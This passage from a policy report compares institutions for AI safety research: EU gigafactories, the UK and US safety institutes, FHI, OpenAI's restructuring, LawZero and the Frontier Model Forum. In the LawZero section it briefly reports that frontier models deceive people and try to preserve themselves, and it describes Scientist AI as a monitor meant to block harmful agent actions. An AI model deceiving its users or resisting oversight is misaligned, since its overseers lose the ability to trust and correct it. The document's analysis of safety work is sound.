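| Public money only, and independence from industry | Public control, with some private money | Companies pay at least 65% |
| A scientist and a political delegate from each member | Political representatives, advised by experts | No joint laboratory for them to govern |
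| Stable long-term funding | Three years at first, with a call for longer commitments | Purchases of computing time |
| One main site | One research centre and up to five computing campuses | Up to seven sites |
| Scientists who come to work together and then return home | In-house teams and a network of partners | Customers who use the computers |

The gigafactories involve some sharing between countries. ECO reported that Portugal was negotiating a joint bid with Spain, and a Polish industry expert told Rzeczpospolita that Lithuania, Hungary, Croatia and Slovakia were ready to use a site in Poland. But researchers who use the same computers don't necessarily have a common research programme or share their results. RAISE pays for research, but through grants to separate teams.

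The Commission's case for the gigafactories starts from the shortage of computing power, which the think tank also emphasised. More than three-quarters of the laboratory's proposed budget was for computing infrastructure, and the gigafactories could supply some of it sooner than a new institution. They would also serve start-ups and hospitals that might never work with a central laboratory. Virkkunen called the latest delay very regrettable, but said that member states had asked for time to arrange finance and contracts because several countries and companies had to cooperate on projects worth billions. Her account explains the slow progress, but not why the Commission chose to buy computing time without also founding a laboratory to use it.

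### Why the Commission did not adopt the plan

Money is the simplest explanation. Horizon Europe has a budget of a little over €95 billion for seven years, or about €13.6 billion a year, and the laboratory would have needed the equivalent of 77% of that. Juijn and colleagues knew that the EU could not divert so much from its existing budget, so they suggested joint borrowing or a mixture of EU, national and private money. The gigafactories have almost the same headline cost as the laboratory, but companies are supposed to pay about two-thirds of it. Investors can expect to earn money by renting out computers, whereas they would have much less reason to pay for basic research.

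Member states also had an interest in hosting their own sites. Juijn and colleagues had warned that governments would want to spread the computers across Europe, which would make it harder to train large models. Governments are now mostly pledging money to help their own national bidders. France, Denmark, Poland and the Czech Republic each promised €100 million for a medium site, while the Dutch government said it had no room in its budget. These governments seem unlikely to pay more for a laboratory in another country. ITER's members accepted such an arrangement only because their own industries would make most of the parts.

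The plan's aims also made safety easy to drop. Petropoulos and colleagues wanted the laboratory to strengthen Europe's economy from its first day and to make AI trustworthy in the longer run. *Why the Commission must think bigger on CERN for AI*, by the think tank's researchers Reddel and Pataki, told the Commission that Europe could win a share of the AI market worth trillions of euros. This was probably a good way to get politicians' attention, but a government that mainly wanted growth could take the computers and leave out the safety boards and the basic research.

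A tenth of the proposed budget, about €1 billion a year, is less than CERN costs and could pay for a substantial safety laboratory, so lack of money does not explain why the Commission founded none. The argument that a small effort would be wasted applies to commercial models, which have to compete for customers. It is much weaker for safety research, because a useful test keeps its value even if a rival has a bigger computer. The laboratory's supporters presented it as worthwhile only at full scale, which gave the Commission little reason to start with a small one, as CERN's founders had done.

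Three of the people behind the two reports have since made a more modest proposal with researchers from RAND and several universities. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) recommended that von der Leyen commission a report on how Europe should prepare for AI that matches human abilities at most intellectual work.

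## Government AI safety institutes and their network

Britain and the United States each founded a small government body to test frontier models and study their risks. Both began as AI safety institutes in November 2023, at the time of the international summit at Bletchley Park, and neither could require a company to hand over a model. The British institute has since grown, while the American one has changed its name twice and lost two directors in 2026. Both belong to an international network whose ten members share test methods, but the network has no budget or staff of its own.

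### A British taskforce becomes permanent

The British institute grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023 with £100 million in initial funding. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, ran it and reported to the prime minister. On 2 November, the last day of the summit, the government announced that the taskforce would become the AI Safety Institute, with Hogarth remaining as chair. According to the government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, the taskforce had in four months built the first team in any G7 government that could evaluate the risks of frontier models. The institute would study subjects ranging from bias and misinformation to the possibility of humanity losing control of AI. It would test models before and after release and have priority access to a new national supercomputer.

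Governments struggle to hire AI researchers because companies pay far more. The British institute could offer technical staff more than normal civil-service salaries, and it recruited several people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

The institute tests company models under voluntary agreements. Sunak's government said it did not want developers "marking their own homework", but no British law obliged them to submit their models. The agreements have still produced results. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an analysis from mid-2026, noted that OpenAI's published documentation for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for its Mythos and Fable models both listed several vulnerabilities that the British institute had found. Neither company's documentation listed any from the American centre, though the centre may have reported some privately.

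The institute survived a change of government in July 2024. The following February, the new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute, dropped bias from its remit and told it to concentrate on serious threats such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and crime.

Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column, put the institute's budget at about £66 million a year and said the government had granted it £240 million in 2025. In autumn 2026, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) announced another £120 million for its testing, research and technical standards. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirmed that the Budget included the money.

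### One American centre, three names

The Commerce Department founded the US AI Safety Institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that develops measurement methods and voluntary standards. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* described the centre as "pro-innovation". Its main duties stayed much the same, as FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* pointed out.

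In September 2026 President Donald Trump ordered government agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence", although the order defined both terms the same way for the time being, according to TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new ‘Super Intelligence Force’*. CAISI became CAISSI, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

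The centre still tests models for dangerous abilities, but its web page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now also lists assessing the state of international competition and looking for hidden malicious behaviour in adversaries' systems. The centre must also guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, and help ensure American dominance of international standards. A minister made these changes by announcement, whereas CERN's members would have had to amend a treaty to make similar changes.

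Congress gave the centre $10 million for 2026, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Published comparisons with Britain differ because they count the centre's funding differently. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) counted only the $10 million and put it at about one-eighth of the British budget. Transformer added half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a government technology fund, for a total of about $15 million, and concluded that the British institute had almost six times as much money and more than three times as many staff.

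### The troubles of 2026

In April 2026 the White House removed the centre's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cited a Washington Post report that officials had realised he used to work for Anthropic, a company in dispute with the administration. Many of the people best qualified to test frontier models have worked for the companies that build them, so excluding former employees leaves few qualified candidates.

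Chris Fall, a former Energy Department official, replaced Burns and resigned in July. A Commerce Department official said everyone had understood the appointment to be temporary (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). NIST's director then became acting head, and the centre still had no permanent director in November.

The centre also lost much of its public role. In May it announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but the White House soon had the announcement removed from its website. In June, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while they put a new executive order into effect. *The Wall Street Journal* reported both instructions, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, in an article republished by Hindustan Times as *White House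 Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Cairncross wanted security considerations to count for more in testing. Some of his colleagues thought the order gave a new group work that the centre was already doing.

The halt was partial. On 17 July, NIST (2026) released an assessment of GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, which found that the model might resist some attacks better than other Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. The centre needs no company's permission to test such models, and a critical report on one does not embarrass an American developer. The centre also kept publishing advice on methods, and in November it asked for comments on NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), a draft guide to measuring how much AI adds to what people can do. The Associated Press overstated the halt in reporting that the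 centre had stopped publishing its research, but the public no longer gets the reports that would matter most, those on the leading American models.

On 8 November the Associated Press, citing two unnamed former government officials, reported that officials had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to an office of the White House. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry, while others argue that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money.

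The British institute is also close to political power. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and in September 2025 a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, became its interim director. These ties probably help officials act on its findings. The American arrangement is more worrying because it is informal and came after officials had restricted publication, so outsiders would struggle to tell whether anyone had changed a result.

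### What a government can offer

Both institutes started quickly because their founders, unlike CERN's, didn't have to find partners or negotiate a treaty. Government bodies can also handle secrets. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the agreements of May 2026 allowed testing in classified facilities with experts from other agencies. Companies often supplied models with some or all safeguards removed so that evaluators could see what the models could do. By then the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. This is deeper access than most outside researchers get, and companies would be slow to grant it to a body that could not protect a model or a dangerous result.

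Governments have influence over companies because they can regulate them or buy from them. But other officials may not listen to a government's own evaluators. In 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable. The centre, part of the same department, seems to have tested the technology days before Anthropic took it offline. Transformer concluded that these tests had little influence, and that the decision resulted from a struggle between presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

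Access remains voluntary in both countries, and a company can choose its evaluators. The heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have promoted independent evaluation firms, whose access the companies can limit. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, asked the Associated Press what role that left for government testing. One role is testing that uses classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks, which private firms generally lack.

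The British government depends on companies for more than access. The package that gave the institute its extra £120 million also includes £100 million for a separate AI laboratory to detect biological threats. OpenAI and Anthropic will supply that laboratory with credits for using their models, nominally worth up to £200 million. The government will find it harder to confront companies that its own scientists rely on.

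### Who could abolish the institutes

Neither institute has a charter that binds a later government. Ministers created the British institute by administrative decision, as part of the science and technology department, so a later minister could close it, merge it with another body or give it different work without an act of Parliament.

The American institute dates from President Joe Biden's executive order on AI, according to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but the institute survived because the Commerce Department chose to keep it. The Commerce Secretary could presumably have closed it, since no law required the department to have one, though Congress could object or attach conditions to its funding.

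In June 2026 the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the centre in law and give it $20 million a year. Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, thought it would eventually need about $100 million. He proposed an amendment for that sum but withdrew it because nobody yet knew exactly what the centre would need. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, agreed that more money would help it recruit specialists who could earn more at companies.

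The bill would also require a study of whether to move the centre out of NIST. Some members of Congress have considered other departments because NIST is part of the Commerce Department, whose task of promoting growth can conflict with safety. One alternative is the Energy Department, which has supercomputers and experience in national security work.

A statute would stop a president from closing the centre by revoking an order, but it would not necessarily make the centre independent. The White House could still remove a director or delay a report unless the law set fixed terms and required publication. The centre would also lack an independent board like the Health Effects Institute's. Britain has no such law either, and its institute has fared better because successive governments have supported it.

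### Ten members and a shared method

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments signed a statement of intent to link their AI safety institutes. They launched the network in San Francisco on 21 November. Its mission statement (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024) lists Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, Britain and the United States as members, but not China.

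The members differ more than the network's first name suggested. The AI Office represents the European Union and also enforces rules on AI companies. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* notes that France created its national institute only in January 2025, two months after the network's launch. Canada gave its institute CA$50 million for five years, far less per year than Britain spends on its own. Centre for Future Generations' *The AI Safety Institute Network* observed that the Seoul agreement let each government decide what its institute should do.

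The network's main joint work has been a series of testing exercises. In the first, in late 2024, institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 on academic knowledge, use of several languages, and whether it invented facts when answering from a supplied text. Small differences in how they ran a test could change the result, which is a serious problem if two governments want to rely on each other's findings.

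Singapore led the second exercise, which gave two models more than 6,000 translated prompts in ten languages. The models' safeguards worked better in some languages than in others. The AI systems that graded the answers sometimes disagreed with human reviewers, so the institutes could not safely rely on AI grading alone. A third exercise, in 2025, tested AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. It covered leaks of private information, fraud and cyberattacks, and focused on how to run such tests rather than on which model did best.

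The first two exercises used models whose weights anyone can download, so the institutes did not need to share privileged access. The exercises showed that governments can develop methods together, but did not test whether they would trust one another with an unreleased American model.

In December 2025, after talks in San Diego, the network became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Hersey and Yoo (2025), in *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name*, described this as part of a wider trend. The UK government, in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, attributed the change to a renewed focus on the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. The new name describes the members' existing joint work and was probably easier for the Trump administration to accept. It also commits them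 to less, because they can measure dangers without agreeing to reduce them.

The network met again in Seoul in 2026 and completed its first guidance on good practice. *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), from Britain's AISI, says the guidance is for independent evaluators, who should decide what a test is for before choosing it, keep settings and scoring comparable, try seriously to bring out a model's full abilities, and keep proper records. Members also published papers on open questions. Canada's institute argued that evaluators should disclose as much as they can about their methods but withhold details that would help someone build a weapon or defeat a safeguard.

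This work is useful, and a government can take part cheaply. However, the members have no common laboratory, and each employs and pays its own staff. If one government closed its institute, the others would lose a partner but no shared property or income.

### The Alignment Project

Britain has gone further in pooling money. In July 2025 its institute launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for outside research on making AI systems behave as intended. The Canadian institute, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and several philanthropic and public research funders supported it. Researchers could apply for up to £1 million each, and some could also receive computing time from Amazon.

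OpenAI and Microsoft joined the funders in February 2026, which brought the total to about £27 million. OpenAI contributed about £5.6 million of this, or a fifth. The project's first round funded 60 research projects in eight countries. Researchers may hesitate to criticise a company that helps pay for their work, but the British institute runs the fund, and no single company provides most of the money.

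The Alignment Project funds people whom the institutes could not easily hire, such as mathematicians who want to stay at their universities. It is a grant programme, not a shared institution, but it shows that governments and rival companies will pay into one fund for AI safety research, at least when the sums are small and the results are not commercially sensitive.

### What the members would have to sign

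To turn the network into a shared institution, its members would have to replace a statement of intent with several binding documents.

- A founding agreement between governments would create a body with its own legal standing and serve as its charter.
- An agreement with the host country would settle taxes, visas and the protection of the body's premises.
- Contracts with companies would give the new body access to their models, since the existing agreements are with individual institutes.
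- A security agreement would decide which staff could see dangerous results or models without safeguards, and whether they could tell their own governments.

The British institute could not sign the founding agreement by itself, because it is part of a department. A treaty would bind the United States most firmly but would need a two-thirds vote in the Senate. A president could sign an executive agreement without the Senate, but a successor could leave it more easily.

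Funding would be another difficulty. Suppose Britain, the United States and Canada each gave 5% of their institutes' annual funding, excluding the American loan and converting at roughly current exchange rates.

| Member | Annual funding | 5% contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | $88 million | $4.4 million |
| United States | $10 million | $0.5 million |
| Canada | $7 million | $0.35 million |

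Britain would pay about 84% of the $5.25 million total, and the shared body would look like a branch of the British institute. A scale based on national income, like CERN's, would make the United States the largest payer. That would be fairer, but the body would depend heavily on the member whose policy has changed most since 2023. A cap on contributions, like the 25% limit in CERN's original convention, would reduce this dependence, though smaller members would have to pay more.

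The AI network could reduce the risk of political withdrawal as IIASA did, by giving its seats to academies or universities. But it would then lose much of what makes the institutes useful, such as their security clearance and their influence over companies. It might do better to have a shared body with independent members develop and publish test methods, while each government's institute uses them on secret models and exchanges results with the governments it trusts.

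A few members could start by paying for a joint team to prepare tests and check one another's results on openly available models. Britain already coordinates the network, so it would be the obvious host. The United States could join later, but its centre has been instructed to resist foreign regulation and secure American dominance of standards, which would make it an awkward partner in writing standards that everyone needs to be able to trust.

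## FHI, OpenAI and LawZero, non-profit bodies founded by researchers

Researchers who set up their own institution usually have no government support, and no treaty binds their funders to keep their promises. Many choose to set up a non-profit, whose directors must use its assets for its stated purpose. In the United States, a state's attorney general can enforce that duty in court, but donors usually cannot once they have given. If the stated purpose is broad, a non-profit can move far from its founders' aims without clearly breaking the law.

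The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, OpenAI in San Francisco and LawZero in Montreal all began with researchers who wanted to protect their work from ordinary academic or commercial pressures. None is shared the way CERN is, but each has relied on several independent funders.

### A research institute inside a philosophy faculty

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 to study humanity's long-term prospects, including the risk of extinction. James Martin, a technology entrepreneur, funded its first three years out of a gift of more than £70 million to the university. In the institute's final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, Sandberg (2024) recalled that FHI had only three salaried researchers besides Bostrom at first and took on less relevant projects to pay the bills.

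Funding became much easier to find after Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* drew attention to the dangers of advanced AI. Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. FHI grew to about 40 staff and helped establish technical AI safety and AI governance as academic subjects.

However, FHI was part of Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy and could not hire anyone or accept a grant by itself. FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails before they could use a small grant that the funder and the university had already approved. Much of the £13.3 million stayed unspent because the faculty first had too few administrators to handle the hiring, and then stopped hiring.

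The faculty froze FHI's hiring and fundraising in 2020, and from 2022 FHI's staff could not update its website. FHI was especially vulnerable to the hiring freeze because it employed researchers for two or three years at a time. The university made it almost impossible to dismiss anyone, so short contracts had let Bostrom take a chance on unusual candidates. FHI extended only about 30% of these contracts. An institute with 40 people on three-year contracts that end at evenly spaced times would lose about 13 people a year and be empty after three years if it could not renew or replace them. FHI lasted a little longer because the faculty sometimes allowed exceptions.

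According to the Future of Humanity Institute's closure statement, the faculty decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining contracts. The university closed FHI on 16 April 2024.

### Oxford's reasons and FHI's mistakes

The university gave little public explanation for closing FHI. It told the Oxford Times that it regularly considered how best to structure research and had made the decision after doing so. In a statement quoted in Cherwell's *Institute accused of ‘eugenics on steroids’ shut down by Oxford University*, it called the decision difficult and thanked the researchers, but also gave no reason for the closure.

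Bostrom gave a more specific account to the journalist Ough in *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute*. He said the university had told him that it lacked the capacity to manage FHI, and that a scandal over a racist email he had written in 1996 played no part. The email became public in January 2023. The university suspended Bostrom while it investigated, then concluded in August that he did not hold racist views and that his apology was sincere. During those months FHI had no working director, and its staff told Ough that the university would not discuss the institute's future with anyone else.

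Sandberg blamed a "gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy", but he admitted that FHI had neglected its relationship with the faculty. Ough found more evidence of this neglect. Staff annoyed the university with small breaches of the rules, such as travelling without risk assessments. Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran FHI's programme for young researchers, resigned in 2021 and wrote to Bostrom that he had put his own research ahead of relations with the university. The faculty also valued papers in prestigious philosophy journals, while FHI valued ideas that might change the world. By then FHI was larger than the faculty, and most of its staff were not philosophers. Ough noted in 2024 that the Global Priorities Institute, a more conventional centre with related interests, had survived under the same faculty, so the faculty's rules alone do not explain what happened to FHI.

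Open Philanthropy, FHI's largest funder, could not save it. The institute asked the foundation to press the vice-chancellor to give it more autonomy, and the request was poorly received. The foundation could refuse to give more money, but this was a weak threat against a faculty that had already stopped FHI from fundraising.

Leaving the university might have worked. FHI's AI governance team left in 2021 to become the independent Centre for the Governance of AI, which has done well. FHI's senior staff discussed doing the same, or moving to a college or the physics department, but they valued their connection with Oxford and none of the plans succeeded. Bostrom later wished he had closed FHI himself in 2019 or 2020. An agreement with the university from the start could have given FHI control of its own hiring and the right to take its grants elsewhere, though it would have been odd to negotiate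 one for a project that was supposed to last three years.

FHI's purpose hardly changed. The wording on its website changed many times, but from 2005 until it closed, it studied the long-term future and how to improve it. Sandberg took some comfort in this, because an institution that outlives its purpose can keep using money that others need.

### What OpenAI promised in 2018

OpenAI had its own board and legal identity from the start, so no university faculty could freeze its hiring. Not For Private Gain's *An Open Letter*, by critics of OpenAI's later restructuring, quotes a 2015 email from Sam Altman. He doubted that anyone could stop humanity from developing AI and thought it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. He suggested a large project whose technology would belong to the world through "some sort of nonprofit". Altman, Elon Musk and several AI researchers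 launched OpenAI that December.

The charter that OpenAI published in 2018 was a statement of principles, not the articles that had legally created the non-profit. It concerned artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defined as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. OpenAI declared that its primary duty was to humanity and promised not to let AI concentrate power unduly.

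OpenAI's most unusual promise was to stop competing with another project and start assisting it if that project shared OpenAI's values, took safety seriously and came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. The clause was meant to prevent a race that left no time for safety.

Outsiders could not easily enforce the commitment, because a rival had no contract to sue on. OpenAI would judge whether a rival shared its values and how close it was to success, and would settle the details case by case. OpenAI also had a reason to judge every competitor unsuitable, because helping one would mean giving up its chance to lead.

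The same charter said that OpenAI had to be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, since advocating safety would not be enough. This commitment was expensive and in tension with the promise to stop competing. OpenAI could have stayed small if it had only studied safety, but to build frontier models it needed as much computing power as the richest companies.

### Capital with a limit on profits

Even before 2018, OpenAI depended heavily on one donor. Musk gave $38 million in its first years, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). OpenAI says that he withheld funding while the founders were negotiating over a profit-making company, and that the investor Reid Hoffman covered salaries. It also says that it rejected Musk's terms because he wanted absolute control, that he then proposed merging it into Tesla, and that when he left in February 2018 he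 supported its search for billions of dollars elsewhere. This is one side's version of a bitter dispute, but it shows how little independence a non-profit has when it cannot pay its staff without a particular donor.

In March 2019 OpenAI created a profit-making arm, OpenAI LP, and moved most of its staff there. OpenAI (2019) said that it would need billions of dollars for computing and staff, and that no existing legal structure would let it raise the money while still serving its mission. Investors and employees could earn a return up to a limit, which for the first investors was 100 times what they had put in. Anything above the limits would go to the non-profit.

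OpenAI added several protections. The non-profit's board controlled the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a financial stake in it, and those members could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission. Investors and employees had to sign agreements that put the charter ahead of their financial returns. Not For Private Gain quotes the operating agreement, under which the company's duty to the mission took "precedence over any obligation to generate a profit". In a later version, OpenAI told investors that it would be wise to think of their money as given "in the spirit of a donation".

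These terms were stricter than most investors accept, but a limit of 100 times the investment would rarely have reduced anyone's returns. The board's control was the protection that mattered, and it depended on members being willing to use it against the company's investors and staff.

### The board dismisses Altman

The board dismissed Altman as chief executive on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. It did not need any investor's permission to do so. Nearly all the staff then threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered to employ them. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

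The directors controlled a company whose value lay mainly in its researchers and in computing power from Microsoft, and they could not stop either from going elsewhere. Many employees also had money at stake, since a share sale completed a few months later valued OpenAI at about $80 billion. But the directors explained their decision badly, and an employee could oppose it out of a sincere belief that it would wreck the company and its mission, rather than out of greed. A board that wants to overrule its chief executive needs evidence it can show the staff, and probably another leader they would follow.

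### The restructuring of 2025

OpenAI next wanted to remove the limits on returns because these limits made it harder to raise the money it now needed. Investors had made up to $26.6 billion of their funding conditional on a restructuring. An early plan would also have ended the non-profit's control. Former employees, legal scholars and others objected, and the attorneys general of California and Delaware, either of whom could have blocked the plan, examined it. After discussions with both, OpenAI (2025) announced in May that the non-profit would stay in control.

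In October 2025 the restructuring took effect and the company became a public benefit corporation, which may make unlimited profits but must pursue a stated public purpose.

| | From 2019 | Since October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investors' returns | Limited, to 100 times the investment in the first round | Unlimited |
| The non-profit's financial interest | Everything above the limits | 26% of the company at the restructuring |
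| The company's duty | Mission before profit | To consider both shareholders and the mission, but only the mission on questions of safety and security |
| The non-profit's control | Its board ran the company | It appoints and can remove the company's directors |

The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, may have gained or lost money by this exchange, depending on how much the company eventually earns. Suppose that the old limits on all investors and employees added up to K, and that the company pays out a total of V. The non-profit would have received V − K under the old rule, or nothing if V was less than K. With its 26% share it receives 0.26V. The two amounts are equal when

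V = K ÷ 0.74, or about 1.35K.

If the limits totalled a hypothetical $100 billion, the foundation would be better off with shares unless the company paid out more than $135 billion. If the company paid out $1 trillion, the foundation would receive $260 billion from its shares, instead of $900 billion under the old limits. In 2019 OpenAI had said that success would probably create orders of magnitude more value than it owed investors and staff. If that was right, the foundation gave up most of the money meant to benefit humanity. In return, it received something certain now, and new investors might have refused to fund growth under the old limits. The attorneys general hired their own financial advisers to check that the exchange was fair to the non-profit.

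The foundation also kept a four-person safety and security committee, led by the computer scientist Zico Kolter. The committee can require OpenAI to reduce a risk and can halt a model's release even if the company's rules would allow it. The agreements with the attorneys general make this control firmer than it was in 2019, because public officials can now hold OpenAI to specific commitments. But it still depends on directors who are willing to act, and nearly all the foundation's directors also joined the company's board. They face the same pressure from staff and investors as the directors did in 2023.

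OpenAI's 2018 charter, including the promise to assist a rival, was still on the company's website in August 2026. By then the company had also published *Our principles*, in which Altman (2026) wrote that AI would give people more capability and agency. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and found that the new one put more emphasis on giving everyone access to AI and on society adapting to each new level of capability. It would be hard to say what would break such principles, whereas the 2018 promise at least named a trigger and an action.

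### OpenAI's defence and Musk's lawsuit

OpenAI argues that it could not have pursued its mission without capital, because donations fell far short of the cost of frontier models, and without such models it would have had little influence over how others built them. It also argues that the non-profit remains in charge and has more to spend on good causes because of its large shareholding. This defence is persuasive if OpenAI had to build AGI itself to make AGI safe. But the founders chose that strategy, and under the charter OpenAI would also consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others to build beneficial AGI.

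Musk took the dispute to court in 2024. He accused Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, of taking his donations for a charity and then turning the charity into a business. He claimed breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

In May 2026, after three weeks of testimony in Oakland, a jury of nine took two hours to reject Musk's claims against OpenAI. Fortune (2026) reported that the jury found only that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. The jury was advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict and dismissed the claims as untimely. OpenAI's lawyer called the suit "a hypocritical attempt to sabotage a competitor", according to Michigan Public (2026). The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) reported that Musk, who owns a rival AI company, called the verdict a technicality and said he would appeal.

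The verdict therefore did not decide whether OpenAI had broken its duties as a charity, but it suggests that lawsuits are a poor defence against mission drift. An institution usually drifts in steps, each of which may look tolerable at the time. OpenAI had announced its profit-making arm five years before Musk sued. A donor who sues after the first step may have too little evidence, but waiting until the change is obvious may leave it too late to sue. The attorneys general achieved more by using their power before the restructuring took effect.

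### LawZero's public money

Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, launched LawZero in June 2025 because he thought frontier models were developing dangerous behaviour, such as deceiving people and trying to preserve themselves. LawZero grew out of Mila, the AI institute he had founded in Quebec. Its main project, Scientist AI, is a system meant to explain and predict events without pursuing goals of its own. Such a system could check an AI agent's planned actions and block any that seemed likely to cause harm.

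According to BetaKit, LawZero chose to be a non-profit to be "insulated from market and government pressures". This protects it from shareholders who want a return, but less so from funders, and LawZero has needed several large ones. *Ottawa will back LawZero as Bengio's research lab seeks money to expand* (Hemmadi, 2026) reported that the Canadian government signed a letter of intent in February 2026 to support LawZero, which was then raising money to grow to more than 200 staff. In July, LawZero (2026) announced a donation of computing resources from NVIDIA, which sells chips to many of the companies whose models Scientist AI is supposed to make safer.

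The largest sum came in September 2026, when LawZero announced CA$300 million from the Canadian and German governments. This is six times the five-year budget Canada gave its own AI safety institute, although Germany is paying part of it. In return, LawZero will open an office in Berlin and expand its computing power in Canada with two Canadian data-centre companies, Hypertec and 5C. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, said the investment would strengthen the country's "sovereign AI capacity" and help to build AI on Canadian terms.

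A government that pays for AI on its own terms may later expect a say in those terms. BetaKit's report mentions no seats on LawZero's board for either government and no special rights to its results, but it also doesn't say who appoints the board. If the directors choose their own successors, the governments' main influence will be their ability to refuse another grant, as the EPA can with the Health Effects Institute. If either government can appoint directors, LawZero's insulation from political pressure will depend on how many it can appoint and what they can decide. Having two government funders should help if LawZero could survive losing one, but this is hard to tell because BetaKit gives only their combined contribution.

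LawZero could also face OpenAI's problem with capital. If it had 200 staff at an average cost of CA$250,000 a year, they would use up CA$50 million annually, and the grant would cover them for six years with nothing left for computing. A frontier model costs far more than that. Public money may be enough if a fairly small system can reliably check a much more capable one. But if Scientist AI has to be about as capable as the agents it monitors, its costs will rise with those of the leading companies, and LawZero will need much larger funders. Bengio has spoken of "providing alternative models people can genuinely trust", which sounds closer to the second, more expensive case.

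### A journal for alignment research

Some shared work needs little money. In early 2026 Dan MacKinlay and Jess Riedel announced a peer-reviewed journal for AI alignment. They thought that theoretical work in particular lacked suitable reviewers. Machine-learning conferences tend to favour measurable improvements in performance, while online forums publish quickly but do not certify quality.

The journal plans to pay reviewers and name them. When it accepts a paper, the reviewers will write a short guide that explains who should read it, what it contributes and where readers should be cautious. Software will help find errors and suitable reviewers. The editors hope eventually to publish papers about a month after receiving them. They decided to start with theory and not to accept replications of experiments yet, to give the journal a clear identity.

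Philanthropists are funding the journal. In the discussion after the announcement, the editors said they had enough money for the first year. They acknowledged that these funders would naturally influence the journal's development, and said they would like a broad range of funders in the long run. A reader asked what would happen if AI companies offered support in the hope of making certain kinds of research more prestigious. One editor replied that the risk of bias, or of appearing biased, would probably outweigh the benefit, but that the journal might consider personal donations from company employees.

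MacKinlay and Riedel are the managing editors for now. They intend to hand editorial and strategic decisions, including what counts as alignment research, to an editorial board of respected researchers. Four scientists already advise them: Geoffrey Irving of Britain's AI Security Institute, Marcus Hutter and Victoria Krakovna of Google DeepMind, and Scott Aaronson of the University of Texas. Having advisers from a government institute and a leading company may help the journal gain respect, although the advisers cannot make decisions for it.

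The announcement set no date for the handover and did not say who would choose the first board. The founders will probably choose it themselves, which is reasonable for a journal that does not yet have a community of authors. A written rule for replacing board members would then matter more than who the first members are. The Royal Society was slow to take over its journal, but the founders of this one have at least announced that they intend to give up control, and have promised to keep accepted papers online even if the journal fails.

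## The Frontier Model Forum and the AI companies' planned standards authority

In July 2023 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, which compete to build frontier models, founded a non-profit for AI safety called the Frontier Model Forum. By September 2026 all of them except Microsoft were planning a second body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which would turn their voluntary safety promises into common rules. The Forum helps its members exchange information and pays for some outside research, and the authority would mainly set standards for testing models, so neither body is a laboratory.

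### What the Forum's members share

The four companies founded the Forum shortly after making voluntary safety commitments to the White House, and Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. It works much like a trade association. Its members fund it, and it publishes reports on what they regard as good practice, such as how to find out whether a model has dangerous abilities.

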